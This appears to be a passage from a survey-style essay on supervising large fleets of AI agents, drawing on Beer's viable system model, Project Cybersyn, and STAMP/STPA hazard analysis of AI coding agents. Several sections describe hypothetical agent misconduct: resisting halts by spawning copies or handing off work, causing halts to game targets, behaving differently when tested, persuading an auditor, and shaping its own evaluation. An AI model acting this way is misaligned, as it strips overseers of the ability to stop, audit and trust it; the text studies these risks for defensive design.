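With *P* at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.05 for goals of 201. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell as they learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their actions or see only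 part of their environment. For randomising agents, the proof requires δ below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities cannot be inferred from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind, so it does not need a predictive model. A supervisor who releases or holds one payment at a time is in a similar position. A division supervisor who has to cut errors over several months without delaying refunds is closer to the agents that need a model. Even there, the theorem is only suggestive, because the probabilities in the firm's environment change if the firm keeps updating its AI agents.

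The theorem may be more useful for studying the agents themselves. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a capable agent's model of the world and use it to check whether plans are safe. The extracted model describes the environment, but it does not show what the agent is trying to do there or whether the agent uses the model to plan. The method also requires the agent to follow the same policy when choosing among test goals as it does at work.

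### Holding a limit without understanding the agent

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator but uses a much weaker notion of having a model. They describe a regulator and its environment as two coupled deterministic machines that change state in discrete steps. The regulator is good if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the pair never leaves once inside it. A regulator is good in this sense exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what it senses and always imply that its goal is met.

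The beliefs may be trivial, as in Virgo and colleagues' example of a doorstop, which has one state and senses nothing. An observer can credit it with the belief that the door is in an acceptable state and will stay there, but unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with each clue, this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

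Software can enforce a spending cap without a model of how the agent reasons. Suppose payment software adds up what each of a firm's agents has paid that day and refuses any payment that would take the total above $2,000. The total starts the day within the cap, and no request can take it over, whatever the agent asks for and why. Somebody does need to know that every payment passes through the software and that the agent cannot change the count, but this boundary is usually far simpler to understand than the agent.

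The cap ensures only that each agent's daily total stays below $2,000. Every payment could still be wrong, and a firm with 1,000 agents could lose nearly $2 million in a day without any agent breaching the cap. A tested boundary is enough by itself when the firm can bear the worst outcome the boundary allows.

An overseer that puts a boundary around a running process also needs a safe way to stop the process. Telukunta and colleagues require that interventions, such as withdrawing a tool or terminating the agent, be able to restore safe operation from any state the agent can reach. Testers can check this for known states without knowing how the agent works internally. They have to check again when the firm gives the agent a new tool, because the tool may let it spend money that the software does not count.

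### Predicting and correcting misbehaviour

Predicting what an agent will do requires a more detailed model than a cap does, because two agents that behave alike today may behave differently tomorrow. Behavioural tests can supply some of that detail. Wang and colleagues draw on Ashby's and Wiener's writing about black boxes to argue that a long enough record of inputs and outputs can replace knowledge of a system's structure, if the inputs bring out the differences in its responses. This condition is hard to meet. If an agent pays any claim that mentions a particular phrase, and no test includes the phrase, its test results will match those of an agent without this flaw.

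Rare failures also take many tests to detect. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. If it fails in one case in 1,000, it has about the same chance of passing 3,000. These figures apply to the agent's later work only if that work resembles the tests and the agent does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

Some rules cannot be checked from one record of behaviour, however detailed, a point Janssen draws from research on computer security. Suppose the firm forbids its agents to let a customer's nationality affect a refund. The log of one refused claim may look proper, and the breach shows only when someone compares it with a claim that differs in nationality alone. A monitor with some information about how the system works can sometimes determine whether a rule was broken when a single outside record is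 not enough. The supervisor therefore needs either matched tests or some access to the system's internals.

To correct a fault, the supervisor has to distinguish causes that need different remedies. An agent might overpay because its price list is out of date, because its instructions are ambiguous or because a customer's message contains hidden commands. The payments could look identical in all three cases, but a new price list would fix only the first. A deviation score of the kind Telukunta and colleagues recommend might flag all three without identifying the cause. If the firm's only remedy is to restore last month's version of the agent, the supervisor doesn't need the diagnosis, but that version may have the same fault.

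A model that predicts well may also mislead an overseer about how to fix a problem. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt and conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires causal knowledge that pursuing new goals in a familiar environment does not. In the firm's records, for example, overpayments may be correlated with long messages from customers. That correlation is enough to decide which payments to inspect, but limiting message length will reduce overpayments only if long messages cause them.

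## Beer's viable system model and its application to AI

Other teams' work can disrupt a team of agents even if its supervisor understands that team well, and so can a change outside the firm that nobody inside is watching. Stafford Beer spent 30 years studying which regulators an organisation needs and how they should fit together. He developed the viable system model through this work, which began when he was an army psychologist in charge of 180 soldiers. He later controlled production at a steelworks and mapped a mathematical model of the brain onto a company that made steel rods. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) calls a system viable if it is "capable of independent existence", and holds that this requires five subsystems and no others.

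### The five functions

System One consists of the units that do the organisation's work. System Two coordinates them, System Three manages them as a single operation in the present, and System Four studies the outside world and the future. System Five holds the organisation's identity and decides policy, which includes weighing present demands against the need to change. The design also includes two special lines of information, a direct audit line, usually written System 3*, and an alarm line, which Beer called the algedonic channel. The functions might look like this in the firm with 1,000 agents.

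| Function | In the firm as a whole | Inside one team |
|---|---|---|
| System One: operations | The ten divisions | The ten agents |
| System Two: coordination | Software that shares out claims and shows every division the others' backlogs | A queue that gives each claim to only one agent |
| System Three: present management | An operations office that sets refund limits and moves agents between divisions | The team supervisor, who assigns work and sets limits for each agent |
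| System 3*: audit | Inspectors who reopen settled refunds | Spot checks of an agent's full record |
| System Four: outlook | Staff who follow new kinds of fraud, new AI models and changes in the law | Somebody who notices that customers have begun to make a new kind of claim |
| System Five: identity and policy | The board | The team supervisor, within the division's policy |
| Algedonic channel: alarm | A line from any agent or team to the board | A line from any agent to the team supervisor |

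Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Beer meant each of the five functions must exist in some form, not that each needs its own department. Even so, the firm lacks some of these functions. Its chart of 110 supervisors and a board shows who commands whom, but nobody on it has the job of coordinating the divisions, auditing them or looking ahead. Nor can any division supervisor manage all ten divisions as one operation, since each is responsible for only one. Unless the firm adds people or software for these jobs, the board will have to do them or they will go undone.

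System Two is the function managers most easily overlook. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer describes a division that makes a material for several others. When its output falls, its managers may be too proud or hopeful to say so clearly. The other divisions start to hoard the material, the finance department objects to the cost of the stocks, and soon everyone is bending the rules to protect their own supply. Beer's remedy is to send changes in the first division's figures automatically and simultaneously to its own management, the other divisions and the corporate centre.

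AI agents can produce such swings without any pride or suspicion. Suppose two divisions take claims from a shared queue that should hold 100 and now holds 150. Each division sees 50 too many and has its agents take 50 more than usual, so the queue falls to 50. Each then takes 50 fewer than usual, and the queue returns to 150. If each adds a safety margin of 10 per cent to its correction, the gap between the queue and its target grows from 50 to 60 and then to 72. Both divisions have responded sensibly to what they saw, and better supervision of either would not help. If a rule has each division correct half the gap, the queue returns to 100 in one step.

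System Four needs a model of the whole organisation as well as news from outside. Beer warns that without System Four, Systems Three and Five tend to collapse into each other, because the people at the top have usually come up through day-to-day management. When something goes wrong below, they become absorbed in the kind of problem they used to solve. A board of former refund managers might spend a morning on one disputed payment while nobody considers how next month's new AI model will affect the limits. Beer likened such an organisation to a cat without its higher brain, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan.

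### The audit line and the alarm line

Routine reports compare events with a stored standard, so they often miss anything the standard did not anticipate. In Beer's design, System Three therefore has direct access to the divisions' operations, in addition to the chain of command and the figures from System Two. Beer described this as a kind of internal audit, not necessarily financial. It can catch errors that routine reports miss, such as a refund that was wrong even though every rule allowed it.

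Beer placed the audit under the supervision of the division's own managers. A firm with AI supervisors would have good reason to change that, because a supervisor that chooses which cases the inspectors see also determines what they find.

The algedonic channel takes its name from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Beer worried that System Three would absorb urgent signals. It reports to the top on how well it keeps operations stable, so its reports would leave out an alarming event that it treats as resolved. A separate filter uses statistical criteria to pick out such events and sends them towards System Five.

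Telukunta and colleagues describe a composite scenario, not a documented incident, in which an alarm of this kind would help. One agent mistakes a harmless login for one made with a stolen password and writes its conclusion in a record that other agents use. Those agents then lock many accounts, and the human staff receive thousands of separate tickets, each plausible on its own. An alarm on the overall rate of lockouts would alert the staff to a problem across the whole fleet.

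The channel can send alerts directly to the top or raise them one level at a time. In CASE, severe alerts skip all the tiers and page an accountable executive. Other versions give each level a fixed time to handle the problem before the alert moves up. If a team and its division each have 15 minutes, the firm's board hears about a run of wrong refunds half an hour after the team does. Direct alerts are faster but expose the board to more false alarms. If each of 1,000 agents sets off one false alarm every 100 hours, the board receives ten an hour. Alarms also cover only what somebody thought to measure, so they cannot replace the audit.

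### Recursion and autonomy

Beer's recursion theorem states that, in a recursive organisation, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". A division of a firm is therefore both one unit of the firm's System One and a complete viable system, with its own coordination, management, outlook and policy. The same holds for each team within the division. Beer required every level to have exactly the same structure. Each part can then regulate itself, and the level above needs to regulate only what the parts can't settle alone.

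According to Corfield's *Stafford Beer* (2023), the parts of a viable system should have as much autonomy as possible without threatening the integrity of the whole. Requisite variety sets the lower limit on autonomy, since no centre can respond to every case in detail. The upper limit comes from the need for the parts to remain parts of the whole. Beer described companies that swing between too little autonomy and too much, centralising everything until the divisional managers resign, then decentralising everything until the company starts to break up.

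A manager cannot find the maximum from the rule alone, because somebody must first decide what would threaten the whole. One way to put a number on it is the error budget, which Telukunta and colleagues borrow from the engineers who keep large websites running. If the firm wants 99 per cent of the next 100,000 decisions to be right, its budget is 1,000 faults. The agents may decide more by themselves while most of the budget remains, and more decisions go to people as faults use it up.

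This sets a measurable limit on autonomy, but it also means that people receive the most cases when the agents are performing worst. The size of the increase depends on how well the intermediate layers handle the problems.

### How local competence determines the load at the top

Suppose that each supervisory layer settles a share *p* of the problems that reach it and passes on the rest. Two layers lie between the firm's agents and the board, so of the 4,000 problems that arise among the agents each hour, 4,000 × (1 − *p*)² reach the board.

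| Share settled by each layer | Problems an hour that reach the divisions | Problems an hour that reach the board |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 10 |
| 90% | 400 | 40 |
| 80% | 800 | 160 |
| 70% | 1,200 | 360 |

If the share of cases each layer handles falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the share it passes on doubles. Across two layers, this multiplies the board's load by four, and a third supervisory layer would raise that to eight. Adding layers reduces the number of cases that reach the top, but makes that number more sensitive to a general decline in competence.

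The decline can matter even if it is confined to one division. Suppose nine divisions settle 90 per cent of problems at each layer, while in the tenth both the teams and the division supervisor settle only half. The nine send the board 36 problems an hour between them, and the tenth sends 100. The board would spend most of its time on one division, even though nine-tenths of the firm's staff are doing well.

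It is also optimistic to assume that both layers settle the same share of problems. Team supervisors settle the easier problems first, so the 400 that reach the divisions are harder on average than the original 4,000. If the division supervisors can settle only half of these, the board receives 200 an hour instead of 40.

In this arithmetic, a problem counts as settled if it goes no further, whether or not the decision was right. At 90 per cent, the supervisors settle 3,960 problems an hour, and if they get 5 per cent of those wrong, 198 wrong decisions an hour never reach the board. A supervisor can raise the apparent rate by closing doubtful cases, which makes the board look less busy without making the firm safer.

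System 3* is the model's protection against this. If inspectors reopened a random 1 per cent of the settled cases, they would review about 40 an hour and find about two errors an hour. They would notice a rise in the firm's overall error rate within a day or so, but they would learn little about any single team. A team that settles 36 cases an hour would have about three in the sample over eight hours. Even if half its decisions were wrong, the inspectors would find only one or two of its errors, among about 16 from the rest of the firm. Inspecting a hundred of the team's cases at once, without notice, would be a better check on that team.

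Beer also proposed a measure of competence that guards against another kind of misleadingly favorable figure. *Actuality* is what a unit achieves now, *capability* is what it could achieve now with its present means, and *potentiality* is what it could achieve if it developed those means within known limits. Productivity is actuality divided by capability, latency is capability divided by potentiality, and overall performance is the product of the two.

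For example, a team might resolve 30 problems an hour when it could resolve 36 with its present tools and 40 with better ones. Its productivity is 0.83, its latency 0.90 and its performance 0.75. If the supervisor saves money by dropping a seldom-used diagnostic tool, capability might fall to 32. Productivity would then rise to 0.94, although the team resolves no more problems than before, and latency would drop to 0.80. Beer blamed managers who improve their figures this way for wrecking companies. In an agent fleet, the team may need the dropped tool in unusual circumstances.

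### What people have done with the model in AI

Fletcher and Khan use the model to diagnose weaknesses in current AI systems. They interpret sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a weak System Five that gives up a stable identity to please the user. They attribute invented facts to a poor connection between Systems Three and Four. Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take over a model that reads it, they attribute to inadequate Systems Two and Three. They regard incident reports, security thresholds and emergency kill switches as attempts to build algedonic channels.

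These assignments are loose analogies. One could as easily attribute prompt injection to System Four, which handles what comes in from outside. Training that rewards answers users like may also explain sycophancy more simply, and Fletcher and Khan report no test that would favour one account over the other. Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on these assignments, is that a model's skill at particular tasks resembles a strong System One and is little evidence of whether the institution around it can coordinate, correct and govern it. For example, a firm could keep buying better agents and still have no one managing the queue they share.

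A more mathematical line of work treats large agents as built from smaller ones and restates Beer's functions in terms of active inference, a theory in which agents reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense. In one version, targets pass down the hierarchy and prediction errors pass up. Its author calls the translation approximate and leaves open how to identify the basic units. It is a sketch for further theory and cannot yet be used to build an oversight system.

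Telukunta and colleagues come closest to a design. Their "federated supervision" applies Beer's recursion to company software. Each functional team runs the complete oversight loop for the agents it owns, within company-wide limits. Below the human level, one tier of software resolves routine problems and a second tier of AI systems investigates the rest. The oversight system also has to monitor itself, for instance by recording whether people answer escalated cases in time.

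The experience Telukunta and colleagues report from their own platforms suggests that a company can build the parts. It doesn't establish that federated supervision catches more faults than a central office with the same staff, which would require comparing the two. Their survey of practice elsewhere doesn't provide that comparison, since all 35 public deployments they scored fell into the lowest band of their maturity scale.

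### Project Cybersyn

Beer's largest trial of the model ran in Chile from 1971 to 1973. Salvador Allende, who became president in 1970, intended to bring hundreds of companies under state ownership. Berrisford, in *Beer's ideas*, quotes an account in which the difficulty was that Allende wanted to replace the price system with central planning but had also promised workers a say in running their factories. Beer's model had an obvious appeal because it promised both central coordination and local autonomy.

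The project, named Cybersyn, had four levels: the firm, the branch, the sector and the whole of state industry. When a lower level was in trouble, alerts went up to higher levels. An online biographical article, also titled *Stafford Beer*, describes a communications network linked to an operations room, where officials could view economic information, make plans and send advice or directives to plant managers. The designers meant workers and lower managers to keep their autonomy.

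Only part of this came into use. The telex network helped the government keep supplies moving during a strike by truck owners in October 1972. The project's engineers built a prototype of the operations room, but no one ever ran the economy from it. The Open University's *Developing a VS method through the viable systems model and Viplan* calls the plan extremely ambitious for the technology of the time. The military coup of September 1973 overthrew Allende and ended the work before the system was complete.

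Cybersyn shows that a government with modest equipment could build a reporting network across many factories within about two years and find it useful in a crisis. It can't show that recursive regulation works better than the alternatives, because the project had no comparison group, ran during an economic and political emergency, and never operated with its full structure. The units at the bottom were also factories staffed by people, who could notice when an instruction made no sense and argue with it.

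### Whose purposes the top serves

Cybersyn also drew the sharpest criticism of Beer. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006) collects the criticisms. John Adams, reviewing a lecture of Beer's in 1973, called the model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" and said it works equally well for a slave and his master. Patrick Rivett asked who controls the controller. Peter Checkland objected that the units have only as much freedom as the cohesion of the system allows, and that someone else defines the system.

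Werner Ulrich made the case most carefully in 1981. He distinguished intrinsic control, a system's ability to keep itself stable without an outside controller, from intrinsic motivation, the ability to choose its own purposes and take responsibility for them. He thought the model provides intrinsic control but not intrinsic motivation. Cybersyn could help workers produce more efficiently, but it gave them no means of deciding what to produce or why. Ulrich accepted that the government's larger purpose was democratic socialism, but he still thought the tool was closer to "managerial fascism".

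Beer often told the story of explaining System Five to President Allende. He had assumed that Allende himself occupied it, but Allende told him that System Five was the people. Beer conceded that observers will disagree about who belongs in System Five and what an organisation is for, but he maintained that the model exposes these disputes rather than causing them.

Thomas adds that the critics never define freedom precisely, and that Beer's writings deal with several things that freedom depends on. He applies a test from the philosopher Karl Popper and concludes that the Chilean leadership was not hostile to democracy.

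That last point is a better defense of Allende's government than of the model. Adams complained that Beer was offering one side in a political struggle a tool for strengthening its control, and whoever holds the top position next can use that tool too. Beer himself observed that a gang of thugs might take over a presidency, as he thought had happened in Chile in 1973.

Part of the objection is weaker when the units are AI agents. Intrinsic control with purposes set from outside is a poor arrangement for factory workers, but it is close to what an overseer wants from software that issues refunds. The rest of the criticism still applies, because the firm's customers are affected by the board's policy but have no place in the firm's System Five. If the board decides that the refund operation should pay out as little as possible, every function in the model can work perfectly and help the board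 do so.

### Whether any case could count against it

Beer accepted that a model cannot be proved and should be judged by whether evidence could show it to be false. He reported that the pattern held as he and others mapped more organisations onto the five functions. But the mapping leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Beer acknowledged that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary, that the number five depended on how he had set up the problem, and that any system belongs to infinitely many chains of larger and smaller systems.

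Beer wrote in *Brain of the Firm* that a System Four always exists, even if it is scattered around the company and nobody recognises it. An observer who accepts this can explain any result, by saying that a company without planners had an informal System Four if it prospered and an inadequate one if it failed.

A common objection is that every existing organisation must already be viable, so applying the model to it reveals nothing. Beer replied that an organisation can exist today and be on its way to collapse, or survive at enormous cost. In support of the model, he said that an experienced user could find about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, including some that managers had deliberately hidden.

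Nobody counted the false leads, which weakens this evidence. Beer wrote that nobody had kept a systematic archive of applications, and most of his own were paid consultancy. His axioms have a similar weakness. One states that the variety of the operating units equals the variety of the six vertical links that hold the organisation together, but his list of axioms includes no procedure for measuring either.

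The model's parts are easier to test than the whole. A firm could give the same stream of claims to two groups of agents, one with a shared coordination rule and one without, and compare how much their queues fluctuate. It could also plant errors and see whether a direct audit finds more of them than routine reports do. Researchers could rate the five functions in a set of organisations before anyone knew which organisations would fail. A negative result in any of these tests would count against one of Beer's claims.

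### Viability and accepting a stop

A firm's owners want the firm to survive, but they want every agent in it to stop when told. These goals conflict under Beer's recursion theorem because, if agents are the System One of a team, each agent should itself be a viable system, with its own identity and the means to maintain it.

In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer held that a corporation has the right to inhibit an autonomous division and, if necessary, to liquidate it. He offered no mechanism beyond common sense for settling the dispute that follows. The right to close a unit is of little use if the unit can prevent it, and Beer warned that a company which leaves a newly bought subsidiary all its variety is likely to find the subsidiary trying to take over its new owner.

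An agent could resist being halted without having anything like a wish to live. If its goal is to keep a backlog below 50 claims, a halt is another disturbance to counteract, because it makes the backlog grow. A sufficiently capable agent might start a copy of itself or hand its work to an agent that nobody plans to halt. An outlook function (System Four) that predicts and prepares for threats to the unit's work would add to the difficulty, because it will treat planned halts as threats unless its designers exclude them.

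One solution is to repeat the model at the lower levels without System Five. Agents would still coordinate through the queue, manage their own steps within limits and notice new kinds of claim. People above them would set their purposes and decide whether they continue to run. A team whose members and supervisor are all AI systems would also have no System Five of its own.

In Beer's terms, this gives up the recursion theorem below the lowest unit that people lead. He thought a viable system might have had a different number of subsystems, but that it needed the closure System Five provides, because only this closure gives it an identity. Units without this closure are regulated parts, not viable systems. Giving up the theorem sacrifices little of the practical benefit, however, because the board's load depends on the share of problems that the lower layers settle, and a supervisor can settle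 90 per cent of them without any tendency to keep itself running.

The firm loses some resilience. A viable unit carries on when it loses contact with the centre, whereas an agent that runs only with permission should finish safely and wait, so a two-hour network failure could stop all 1,000 agents. The firm also needs spare capacity, because the firm as a whole is now responsible for survival. If the board halts one division and shares its work among the other nine, each takes on about 11 per cent more. If they lack the capacity, the board has a reason to leave a faulty division running.

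Removing System Five from the design does not by itself remove the agent's incentive to avoid a halt, because that incentive came from the goal. The firm could change the goal to keeping the backlog below 50 *whenever the agent has permission to run*, so that halted hours do not count. The agent would then gain nothing by preventing a halt in an ordinary hour, but it might gain from causing one when it is about to miss the target, because that hour would not count against it. The designers would have to make sure that the agent can neither cause nor prevent halts.

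Fletcher and Khan list accepting interruption and correction among the abilities a more general AI should have, but they do not offer a design for achieving this. Telukunta and colleagues recommend timed kill-switch drills. A firm could learn more from these drills by announcing only some of them to the agents. If agents that expect a halt hand their work to other agents, the switch may pass its timing test even though the activity it was meant to stop continues.

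## Safety control structures from accident analysis

Beer derived his layers from what an organisation needs to survive. Other layered designs come from accident analysis, in which researchers ask which limit a system broke and who could have enforced it.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) treats the control of risk as work for a whole society, at levels running from legislators through managers and work planners to system operators. For the firm with 1,000 agents, legislators decide what customers are owed, a regulator writes detailed rules, the board sets limits, supervisors apply them and agents pay the refunds.

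According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, an online summary of the paper, Rasmussen thought that researchers could not explain modern large-scale accidents while a separate discipline studied each level. He also thought that people never follow rules exactly, so an investigator who compares their actions with the rules can nearly always find an error to blame. His alternative, migration to the boundary, describes how ordinary work drifts towards the limits of safety.

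Suppose team supervisors must read every claim above $200 in full. When the backlog grows, one supervisor skims a claim, nothing goes wrong, and skimming becomes normal. Other teams save time in other ways. The firm's safety margin shrinks even though nobody decided to reduce it and the board's written limits haven't changed.

### Accidents as failures of control

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general accident model that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built on systems theory. Investigators had usually described an accident as a chain of failures leading back to a root cause. Psych Safety's summary of the paper gives two objections to this approach: the investigator chooses where to stop tracing the chain, and chains deal poorly with accidents in which every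 component worked as designed.

For example, one of the firm's agents might cancel and refund a duplicate order while another agent, handling the customer's complaint, refunds the same order. Both agents follow their instructions, but the customer gets the money twice. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system fails to enforce a safety constraint. Here, no controller enforces the constraint that the firm refunds each order only once.

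STAMP models a system as a hierarchy of control loops. Each controller has a process model, which is its belief about the state and behaviour of what it controls. If that model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even if its reasoning is sound. Suppose an update makes the agents send refunds immediately instead of at midnight. A supervisor who hasn't heard about the update puts off checking a suspicious refund at 4 p.m., expecting to have eight hours to cancel it, as would have been true the day before.

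*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways people can hold a wrong process model of an AI system. They may believe it pursues the goal its designers intended when training rewarded something slightly different. They may underestimate its abilities and give it weak safeguards, or overestimate its abilities and give it work it cannot do. They may also miss a change in its surroundings since the last test, or trust good behaviour that the system shows only during testing.

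Beer's viable system model also uses nested control loops, but STAMP is used to analyze how limits are enforced rather than how an organization survives. For each limit, the analyst identifies who enforces it, what commands they use and what information they rely on. The firm could enforce its limit on wrong refunds by halting all its agents permanently, but it would soon go out of business.

The difference narrows if analysts count business failure as a loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) lists lost revenue among the outcomes an AI company would find unacceptable. Even then, STAMP does not require each agent to be viable, so it avoids the conflict in Beer's model between an agent's survival and its acceptance of being stopped.

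### The four steps of STPA

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method based on STAMP for finding hazards before they lead to an accident. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a tutorial on the method. The firm could apply STPA's four steps as follows.

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as paying a thief. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, such as an agent being able to pay without a valid claim. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is that no agent may pay without a valid claim.
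2. Draw the control structure. The diagram shows every controller, the commands that go down and the feedback that comes up.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts look for circumstances in which it would create a hazard.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

The third step considers four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to a team supervisor's command to halt an agent.

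| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor leaves an agent running while it pays a thief |
| Given when unsafe | The supervisor halts an agent that has debited one account and not yet credited the other |
| Wrongly timed | The supervisor halts the agent after the money has gone |
| Wrong duration | The supervisor lifts the halt before anyone has fixed the fault |

In the fourth step, Carlucci and colleagues look for causes at four points in the control loop. A controller may choose the wrong action despite correct information, or because the information was false or late. A correct command may fail to reach the process, or may reach it without having the effect the controller expected.

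### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues apply STPA to an AI agent that writes software inside the company that developed it. They reconstruct a generic company from public documents and do not claim that any particular developer works this way. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

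The diagram has three controllers above the company's codebase.

| Controller | Commands |
|---|---|
| Safety and security staff | Stop the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's response |
| Software engineer | Instruct the agent by chat; change its permissions; stop it |
| Coding agent | Write code; run commands on the company's computers |

Feedback goes up from the code to the agent and from the agent to the people, who see its replies, its proposed changes and the sessions that automated monitors flag. The agent is both a controller of the codebase and a process that people control.

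Carlucci and colleagues name six losses and eight hazards, then examine the seven commands in turn. They use one instance of a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another to group them into 35 general causes. For example, both the safety staff and the engineer can stop the agent, so the safety staff may never give the command because they assume the engineer will.

### A stop command that comes too late

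One of the unsafe control actions is a stop command that the safety staff give after the agent has produced harmful output. The study traces it to four causes, and each needs a different remedy.

- The staff see that they must act, but the company's procedure takes too long. They need authority to stop the agent without waiting for a meeting.
- The warning exists but waits in a queue or gets lost on its way to them. They need a faster channel.
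- The warning reaches them among a mass of routine data. They need better filtering.
- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output. A stop cannot recall it, so the company has to hold the output back beforehand.

The last cause shows why faster staff decisions may not be enough. Public documents suggest that human review begins about 30 minutes after an agent's interaction ends. If staff then needed ten minutes to decide, and automated systems put new code into use 15 minutes after the interaction ended, the stop would come 25 minutes too late. If staff decided in one minute, it would still come 16 minutes too late.

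Carlucci and colleagues propose changing the design of agents that work too fast for their overseers, either by slowing the agent or by holding its output until the overseers catch up. In this example, the company would have to hold new code for more than 40 minutes. It could limit the delay to code that affects important systems, if it can identify that code.

A fixed hold may also be too short, because the 30 minutes begin only when the interaction ends. If an agent works for eight hours and makes a harmful change at the end of the first hour, review comes seven and a half hours after the change. The company would have to hold everything until the run ended, or have a person or an automated system review the work during the run.

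### What the studies have tested

Nobody has confirmed that this chain of events occurs in a real AI company. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they say that confirming it would require operational records that only developers have.

The earlier *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) leaves a similar gap. It examines a hypothetical research agent with access to a company's secret code, starting from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In one scenario, the command that resets the agent's memory between tasks has a bug, nothing checks whether the reset worked, and the controlling software treats the memory as empty. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious.

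Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The scenarios add human and organisational causes to the original sketch, but that sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. No second team analysed the same system with another method in the same amount of time. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

His best evidence of practical value comes from a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found a number of defects. According to Google, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of online services, and the estimate relies on hindsight.

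Barrett and colleagues provide a table of AI-related causes to prompt analysts in the fourth step. They demonstrate it on an invented intelligence agency whose AI agents search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the table easy to apply but did not compare it with other methods. Their detailed work covers one human controller and one process containing AI, and excludes higher layers of management, regulation and interaction among several agents. The table therefore offers little help with the upper layers of a structure like the firm's.

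Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) came closer to real systems in *From Silos to Systems*, where they applied STPA to a tool that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew on contact with researchers, interviews and a workshop. The four steps of STPA still worked, but the analysts had to adapt them to opaque models and complex outputs. The researchers studied how to use the method and what it offers an analyst, not whether it makes accidents rarer.

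A better test would plant faults in a working agent system and give two teams equal time to look for causes of harm, one using STPA and the other using the company's usual workshops. Mylius recommends a simpler pilot, in which a company compares the STPA results with its existing list of risks and records what the exercise cost.

### A task layer and an oversight layer

STPA can show how a supervisor's command goes wrong, but a company must also decide who supervises. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the AI system, its users and the organisation of their work. The oversight layer contains the people who have a duty to watch that work, along with their tools and rules. These people monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene, then monitor the effects.

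Gaube and colleagues expect that effective oversight will often need at least three layers. In the firm, real-time oversight would include a team supervisor who holds back a wrong refund. Systemic oversight would include developers who notice the same error across many teams and retrain the model. Compliance oversight would include an officer who demands a change because the refunds break a rule.

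These layers differ in purpose and often in speed, so they need not match the ranks on the firm's organization chart. One person can also work in two layers. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to make a diagnosis, corrects its output and reports a pattern of errors to the people responsible for the system.

The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Carlucci and colleagues list the same weakness for stopping the coding agent. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. Their four cases test whether the template is feasible and useful for planning, so they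 do not establish that it has this effect. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact.

### Whether the diagram matches the company

An analyst who leaves a connection out of the diagram may never look for the accidents it could cause. Carlucci and colleagues' STPA diagram puts the codebase at the bottom, under the agent's control. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a way of studying how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. This second analysis drew attention to a loop in which the agent reads the existing code before its next task, so its own past code and tests gradually become the standard by which people and software judge its new work. The STPA had listed the general hazard of a system influencing its own evaluation, and the second analysis described how routine use could cause it.

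The loop was one of four patterns they found. In another, which resembles Rasmussen's drift, exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. A diagram of the control structure drawn in January could still look correct in December even though every safeguard on it had weakened.

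Defenders of these methods accept that two analysts might draw different diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues reply that the methods make such judgements open to audit, and their own tables support this. The tables list the delay from relaying a command through an intermediary as a cause of a stop that never happens, but not of a late stop. A reader can spot the omission because the tables record the links between causes and failures. This is an advantage over an unrecorded discussion, provided somebody checks the tables.

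A line on the diagram may also show authority that nobody has in practice. In one of Mylius's scenarios, security staff detect an attempt to leak secret code, but competitive pressure delays the shutdown, and the staff lack the authority to enforce it against research leaders. Better feedback would not help, because the staff already know what is happening.

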